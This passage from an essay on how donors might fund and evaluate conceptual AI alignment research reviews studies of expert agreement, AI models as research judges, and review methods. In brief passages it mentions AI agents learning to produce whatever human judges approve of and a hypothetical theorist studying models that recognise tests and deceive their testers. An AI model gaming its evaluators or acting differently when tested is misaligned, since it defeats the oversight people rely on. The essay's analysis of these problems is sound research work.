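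Autonomous directors reduce this risk but don't remove it, because they share a leader and an enthusiasm for automation, and Coefficient is their only funder for now. Convergent advises its teams to find a mix of funders. Many small institutes aren't fully independent either, since they also depend on Coefficient and recruit from the same circles.

New organizations also take people from old ones. If Resolution hires 60 researchers and 45 of them would otherwise have worked on alignment elsewhere, it adds 15 people to the field, and the rest of its contribution must come from making the other 45 more productive. Resolution acknowledges that experienced founders are scarce and that it may add to the shortage. The security institute has already lost much of the team that ran the Alignment Project. This may be partly why it no longer expects to run a similar programme in 2026, though changes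 in budget or priorities could also explain it.

Newcomers may also lose out. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who need substantial mentoring, and if it recruits the people who mentor them, fewer newcomers will get the chance to develop their own ideas. Its founders consider this a real drawback, because new ideas become more valuable when AI can do more of the routine work. They plan to publish openly, recommend smaller groups to donors and use a small part of the grant to fund outside research.

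That regranting budget could help conceptual work a good deal if Resolution used it to support people who disagree with its approach. That is awkward to ask of any organization, and an outside funder would probably do it better. The $160 million could instead pay 213 people $150,000 a year for five years, but the field couldn't currently supply that many independent theorists. For now, this shortage is a better argument for a large organization than any evidence that large organizations have more good ideas.

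## Judging conceptual progress without an agreed metric

A donor who pays a theorist's salary for five years, or gives an institute general support, still has to decide later whether the money did any good. For conceptual work, that decision depends on judgement, so a funder needs to know how often well-informed people agree.

### How often experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement about AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals in sets of three. Four researchers scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored it again. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not heard the conversation, to see whether the preferences were more than personal taste.

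Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Discussion seemed to help only when a researcher reported strong confidence, where agreement was 59% before and 68% after. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate 77% agreement on the 92 pairs in the final test, but this estimate leaves out the less clear cases that grantmakers also have to decide.

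If one proposal in each pair really is better and researchers make mistakes independently, 53% agreement means that each researcher picks the better proposal about 62% of the time, and 68% agreement means 80%. Under these assumptions, a single researcher's opinion is weak evidence of which proposal is better.

Some of the disagreement would be easy to remove. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalize or how future AIs would behave, and another 21% from different views about how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and one reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time would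 probably prevent the misreadings, but it wouldn't settle questions such as how future AIs will behave.

All of these proposals were for experiments, and an AI model wrote them. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) found more agreement about conceptual work than one might expect if it were even harder to agree on than experiments, but they asked a smaller question. Raters judged how good a particular objection to a position was, not whether the position was right. They used scales from 0 to 1 for things like how central the objection was, how strongly it succeeded and how clearly it was written.

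One example is an argument that is meant to derive an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another objection is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, since anyone who calls all her beliefs true has endorsed her moral beliefs as well. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Both objections open with the same sentence and sound equally clever, yet all three raters scored them far apart, while the AI model Claude Opus 4 gave the first objection 0.9.

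Cooper and colleagues also had four people rate the same 52 objections, and two more rate some of them. On the objections that all six had rated, each person's first ratings differed from the group's final average by between 0.06 and 0.15. After seven or eight hours of meetings, the differences were between 0.04 and 0.07. Raters largely agreed about how strong an objection was even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. Three large disagreements remained, one about what a text meant, one about how compelling an intuition was, and one about whether the original author had already allowed for the objection.

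Four of the six raters had co-written the study, so they knew the rating scheme unusually well. People who talk for hours may also come to agree for bad reasons, although the raters had instructions not to change their ratings just because others disagreed. And the raters judged objections of a few sentences, which are much smaller than a research programme. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of whether experts agree that a conceptual programme has made progress. A funder can get closer to what Cooper and colleagues measured by asking reviewers about a programme's main arguments, one at a time, before asking for a verdict on the whole.

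### AI models as judges

A funder with too few people to read research probably can't yet rely on AI models to judge it instead. On the 92 pairs, the best model that Baig and colleagues tried, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Most of the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

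Models do better at judging single arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that combines an enlarged set of rated arguments with tests of consistency and decision theory. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. The highest score to expect is about 91, because the experts' own ratings are noisy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that this noise limits the correlation between a perfect judge's ratings and the experts' to about 0.85. So a model could reasonably check a reviewer's assessment of an objection, but it shouldn't choose between research programmes.

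Even that help may be small. When Emery Cooper, the main rater, reviewed the ratings with model judgements available, the ratings' average distance from the group's final view fell from 0.12 to 0.08. Cooper thought most of the benefit came from reviewing the ratings a second time, and a funder can get that benefit by asking reviewers to reread their own reports a week later.

Models also approve too many unsound proposals. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned 1,099 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR back into proposals by removing the results. They then asked 12 models whether each proposal's experiments could properly test its hypotheses. On average, the models approved 92% of the proposals whose papers reviewers had considered sound, but also 74% of the unsound ones. When told to be strict, they approved only 20% of the unsound proposals and 36% of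 the sound ones. If a funder received 50 of each, models given the usual instructions would approve about 83 proposals, 55% of them sound. Models told to be strict would approve 28, 65% of them sound, but would reject 32 sound proposals. These models are no longer the newest, but most of the newer ones that Baig and colleagues tested did little better than chance at comparing proposals.

Another approach is to train a model on a field's past decisions. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to read short descriptions of published papers' research questions and predict which of four journal tiers had accepted each paper. In management research, their best single model was right 59% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A majority vote of journal editors and board members was right 42% of the time.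 The human raters barely agreed with one another, so the model apparently learned a consistent pattern in the field's decisions that individual members can't reproduce on their own.

The model learned where papers get published, though, which Gong and colleagues call a proxy for quality. A model like this would show a funder which work resembles past successes. It also needs thousands of examples (4,479 for management), and conceptual alignment research has no journal ranking to draw them from.

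### Mistakes that a whole field shares

Experts can also agree because they are all making the same mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to argue that people's judgement on some fuzzy tasks is systematically wrong. Physicists eventually corrected their mistake because they could run experiments and try another theory. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because they might discover their mistake only by releasing a dangerous system.

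The argument mainly concerns research by AI agents, which learn to produce whatever human judges approve of. But much of it also applies to funding human research. Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains such errors too, and they compare people checking an AI's research to a funding body checking what a grant produced.

Review removes only the errors reviewers notice. Suppose a programme makes 100 arguments, of which ten have obvious flaws and ten have subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Ten flawed arguments survive, nine of them subtle. A second review of the same kind would catch only about two of those ten. If a researcher learns what reviewers look for, an even larger share of the surviving flaws will be subtle, whether or not the researcher intends to deceive.

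The surviving errors may also be related. Ten papers might each give a different reason to think a model is safe while all assuming the same account of how models behave. If that account has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 20% chance that all ten fail together, however carefully each author worked. A funder who counts the papers as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Reviewers from the same circle as the authors probably share the assumption and may not notice it.

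A summary can describe every result correctly and still overstate what they add up to. Bowkis and colleagues point out a similar trade-off when an AI agent selects a few key papers for people to check. The papers are easier to assess together, but people have to trust the agent's selection. Funders who rely on a grantee's summary have to trust the grantee in the same way. They would do better to ask which assumption most of the work depends on and who has seriously tried to refute it.

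### Reading a few works closely

HHMI asked its investigators for five papers at renewal, and since 2010 Germany's main research funder has also limited how many publications an applicant may list. Nobody knows how much the five-paper limit contributed to HHMI's results. A funder of conceptual work could ask for two or three pieces, with a page on what each one changed, and pay someone to read them carefully.

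Limiting the list weakens the incentive to publish a lot but doesn't remove it. If the quality of a researcher's papers varies at random along a bell curve, the best of five will be about 1.2 standard deviations above their average, and the best of 20 about 1.9, so a researcher who writes more will look better even if their papers are no better on average. Grantees will also tend to submit their most polished work, which in this field often means a theorem. The funder can respond by reviewing one extra piece chosen at random from the rest of the grantee's work.

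A funder can also test whether the grantee's selection is representative. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new documents, then scoring those documents by how well a second agent, given only them, can predict the conclusions of the rest. A funder could try this with human readers. If an outside reader finishes the three chosen pieces and is then surprised by the conclusion of a fourth, the grantee has left something out.

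Before its 2016 grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy had outside academics and its own technical advisers review three recent MIRI papers. It concluded that the work was roughly what a bright but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The following year it gave MIRI a grant several times as large, partly because one machine-learning researcher admired a different paper. Both reviews may have been fair, but the verdict evidently depended a good deal on who the reviewers were and which papers they read.

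### Discussion before scoring

Readers who disagree about a piece of work can discuss it to find out why. Each reader first scores the work alone and states how confident they are. The readers then meet and score it again, and the funder keeps both sets of scores. The evidence that discussion helps is mixed. The discussions Baig and colleagues organized helped only among confident researchers. Cooper's raters converged much more, but they spent far longer and had narrower questions.

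When readers discuss their scores, a fluent or senior reader can easily persuade the others without being right. The funder can compare the scores from before and after the discussion, then ask each person whose score changed which point changed their mind. "I had missed the second condition" is a good answer, but "she knows this area better than I do" means the funder has lost an independent opinion.

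Careful discussion takes a manageable amount of time. Rating a short objection took Cooper and colleagues about five to 15 minutes. With four raters and seven or eight hours of meetings, 52 objections would take roughly 65 hours of people's time, or an hour and a quarter per objection. Assessing the ten most serious objections to a theorist's main argument would therefore take about 12 hours, plus time to read the work itself.

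### Paying people to object

Readers who talk to each other still won't find a flaw none of them is looking for. A funder can pay critics to look for one, as ARC in effect did when it invited people to break proposals for eliciting latent knowledge. Cooper's scales are useful when other people then judge the objections.

Suppose a theorist proposes a definition of an agent. One critic objects that it misses the property that makes agents dangerous, but gives only a weak reason. Judges might rate this objection 1.0 for centrality and 0.2 for strength. Another critic proves that the definition misclassifies a kind of thermostat, and judges might rate that objection 0.3 for centrality and 0.9 for strength. Multiplying the two ratings gives 0.20 and 0.27, so neither objection weakens the definition much. Cooper and colleagues recommend using the product because raters often can't agree whether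 an objection is central but weak or strong but not central. Their answer depends on what they think the critic was trying to show.

Critics who get a fee for each objection will send plenty of trivial ones, so the funder should pay for their time, perhaps with a bonus for objections the judges consider both central and strong. In a small field, critics may be lenient with a friend or with somebody who might review their work next year. Theorists can also avoid criticism by being vague, because vague claims are very hard to refute. Judges should therefore rate the clarity of the theorist's work as well as the critics', and if nobody can tell exactly what an argument claims, they should treat that as a failure of the argument.

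A funder can also test how well its critics find errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team hides errors in a set of research papers and another tries to find them. A theorist could plant five flaws in an old argument. If the critics find only three, they would probably miss many real flaws of the same kind. They might do much worse on an error that the whole field makes, which the theorist therefore wouldn't know how to plant.

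### Abandoned approaches and recorded forecasts

Much of what a good theorist learns is that something won't work, and people rarely publish this. MIRI did in 2020, when it announced that its main new line of research had largely failed. A funder can ask grantees for a running list of the questions they have answered, dropped or replaced, with a paragraph of reasons for each. In Wentworth's story about Alice, who spends months on a hard problem, such a list would be all she had to show for her work.

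A grantee can easily pad the list by dividing one dead end into six or raising a question in order to close it, so the funder should never count the entries. It should read the reasons given and show the important ones to somebody who still believes in the abandoned approach. If that person accepts the reason, or has to modify the approach to avoid it, the grantee has probably found a real problem. Grantees may also give up on an approach too early, and the people who still believe in it are the most likely to notice.

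A good conceptual argument often seems obvious once somebody has made it, and forecasts can help show what it added. At the start of a grant, the theorist and a few sceptical readers can write down a probability for each of the main possible answers. If everybody was already 95% sure of the eventual conclusion, the work added little, but it probably added something if a sceptic went from 20% to 60% and can say which step changed their mind.

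MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a preprint whose twelve coauthors recorded their predictions before AI agents attempted some research questions. The judges had already spent months researching the same questions, so few people are better qualified. But the sample was just five runs on two papers, and a conceptual question may have only one or two such judges anywhere.

Funders shouldn't turn forecasts into a score. Someone with a 70% chance of being right on each forecast will get eight or more out of ten right 38% of the time, and five or fewer 15% of the time, so ten forecasts are very weak evidence of a person's judgement. A theorist who expected to be paid for accuracy would also make safe forecasts. The sceptics' changes of mind are harder to manipulate, provided that the funder chooses the sceptics. But a false argument can also persuade sceptics, so their changes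 of mind don't show that the argument is true.

### Use by other researchers

A conceptual result may matter most when somebody else acts on it. For example, early arguments about deceptive models gave later experimenters something to test. A grantee could name up to three people outside their group who changed what they did because of the work, and the funder could call them to ask what they would have done without it. This would pick up effects that citations tend to miss, such as a team abandoning a method after reading a critique.

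Counts, such as citations, are a poor substitute for phoning other researchers to ask whether the work changed their plans. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan, Yilin and yix (2025) tried to measure research taste by whether a model could predict how fast papers would gain citations, but they suspected the measure was flawed. On the phone, friends may exaggerate each other's influence, so the funder should ask for details that would be awkward to invent, such as a cancelled experiment. Convenient tools also find users sooner than difficult ideas do, and a wrong idea can have many users. A lack of users after three years is therefore weak evidence against a theorist, but a specific change in somebody's plans is fairly good evidence that the work was at least understandable and relevant.

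### Delayed and public review

Waiting lets reviewers see whether an idea held up. Each December, readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of this research appears, nominate, review and then vote on posts from the previous calendar year. By then a post is between one and two years old, so critics have had time to reply and its author may have changed their mind. Authors sometimes review their own posts and explain what they now think they got wrong, which a funder would want to know.

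The votes are less useful than the reviews. The voters mostly belong to the community that produced the work, so they are likely to share its blind spots. Popular authors and readable posts also have an advantage in the vote. Waiting a year or two allows more time than most grant reviews do, but some novel papers need many years to be recognized. A funder could build on the forum's review by paying two outsiders to assess the same posts and looking at where they disagree with the vote.

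Journals have people from outside the community assess the work, and Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown shows that philosophy journals will publish some of this research. But a funder can learn from an acceptance only that the paper met the journal's standard, and authors learn to write what referees like. A funder can learn more from published reviews, because they include the reviewers' reasons. The ILIAD conference's proceedings pay reviewers and ask them to write an abstract for the paper, so readers get a short account from somebody with no stake in making the work sound important. Reviewers who publicly sign their reviews or abstracts may soften their criticism, and a funder who wants a blunt opinion may have to ask for it privately.

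### A three-year grant

This example, with invented figures and results, shows how these methods might fit together. A funder pays a theorist $150,000 a year for three years to study when evidence of a current model's honesty is also evidence about a much more capable model.

| Time | What the theorist sends | What the funder does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Two pages on why the question is confusing, with probabilities for the main possible answers | Chooses two sceptical readers and records their probabilities |
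| Month 12 | One draft, the objection the theorist finds hardest to answer, and a list of what they have dropped and why | Pays both readers to spend a day on it and two hours talking to the theorist; makes no decision about money |
| Month 36 | Two or three finished pieces, the updated list, and names of people who have used the work | Adds one piece at random, pays two critics, sends their objections to the theorist for a reply, and has four judges rate them before and after a discussion |

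At month 12 the theorist reports that the original question was two questions: whether the stronger model can tell a test from real use, and whether it is honest for the same reasons as the weaker model. The theorist has dropped the second for now because nobody can yet say what would count as a model's reasons. The readers here only have to judge whether the distinction is real, and they think it is. Under a contract with fixed milestones, dropping the second question might look like a failure to deliver half the project.

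The grant ends early if the theorist commits fraud, takes another full-time job or stops engaging with the question. To judge the last condition fairly, the readers check for something to read at month 12 and, if there is nothing, check again at month 18. If there is still nothing, the grant stops and the theorist gets six months' pay. The grant doesn't end because of a mistaken draft, a change of question or a year without an answer.

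The funder also omits counts of papers, citations, forum votes, talks, theorems and entries on the list of dropped questions from the forms it gives to readers and judges. The theorist is free to publish papers and prove theorems, but this work affects the decision only if it appears in the pieces that somebody reads.

By month 36 the theorist argues in the main piece that honesty tests carry over to a stronger model only if that model has no new way of recognizing a test. The first critic objects that nobody could confirm this condition, so the argument would rule out almost all evidence. The judges rate this objection 0.9 for centrality and 0.6 for strength, a product of 0.54. The second critic shows that the theorist misdescribed an experiment, which the judges rate 0.1 for centrality and 1.0 for strength, a product of 0.10. The theorist corrects the description and narrows the claim to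 cases where a model is deliberately deceiving its testers. One sceptical reader's confidence in the theorist's answer rises from 20% to 55%. The other reader stays at 20% and explains why. A team that tests models confirms that it redesigned one of its evaluations after reading a draft.

The funder now has a clear claim, a serious objection with a partial answer, one sceptic who has changed position, and one team that changed its plans. Renewing the grant would be reasonable, and so would declining if the money could do more elsewhere. The procedure doesn't settle the choice, but the funder can write down its reasons in enough detail for others to dispute them.

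This review would take about 100 hours of reading and discussion. At $150 an hour, that is $15,000, or a little over 3% of the grant. The same review wouldn't make sense for the average grant from Manifund's regrantors, because it would cost more than the research.

A theorist who knows that critics are coming may still prefer a modest claim that nobody can attack. To discourage this, the judges should rate the claim's importance, assuming it is true, before they see any objections. They will disagree more about importance than about the objections, because importance depends on how they expect AI to develop. Many of the disagreements between Baig's researchers also depended on such expectations.

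### Telling depth from confusion

A sceptical donor could reply that all of this is an elaborate way of asking people's opinions. Deep work and confused work can both be abstract, hard to follow, and without results for years. On this view, a donor who gives up metrics has no defence against a confident person who isn't making progress.

The donor is too pessimistic about individual arguments. Three raters easily distinguished a confused objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument from a similar-looking correct one, and raters usually ended up with similar ratings on harder cases. Clarity can even be roughly measured, for example by having two readers independently apply a proposed definition of an agent to 20 systems that its author never discussed. If they agree on 18, the definition has a definite meaning, although it may still be wrong. If they agree on only 11, the author hasn't yet explained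 the definition and may not have understood it.

Metrics don't protect the donor much anyway, since a confused researcher can still publish, collect citations and prove theorems.

But the objection holds in some cases. Early on, a new way of thinking may be too half-formed for even its author to apply consistently, and a definition that fails the 20-system test in its first year might pass in its third. The objection also holds when a disagreement comes down to intuition, as happened with one of the three that Cooper's raters couldn't resolve. And it holds for the direction of a whole programme, because researchers can spend years building good arguments on a bad assumption. Outsiders can help only if they understand the work well enough to find the assumption, and by then they may share it. A metric wouldn't help the funder either, because whoever chose it would probably have made the same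 assumption.
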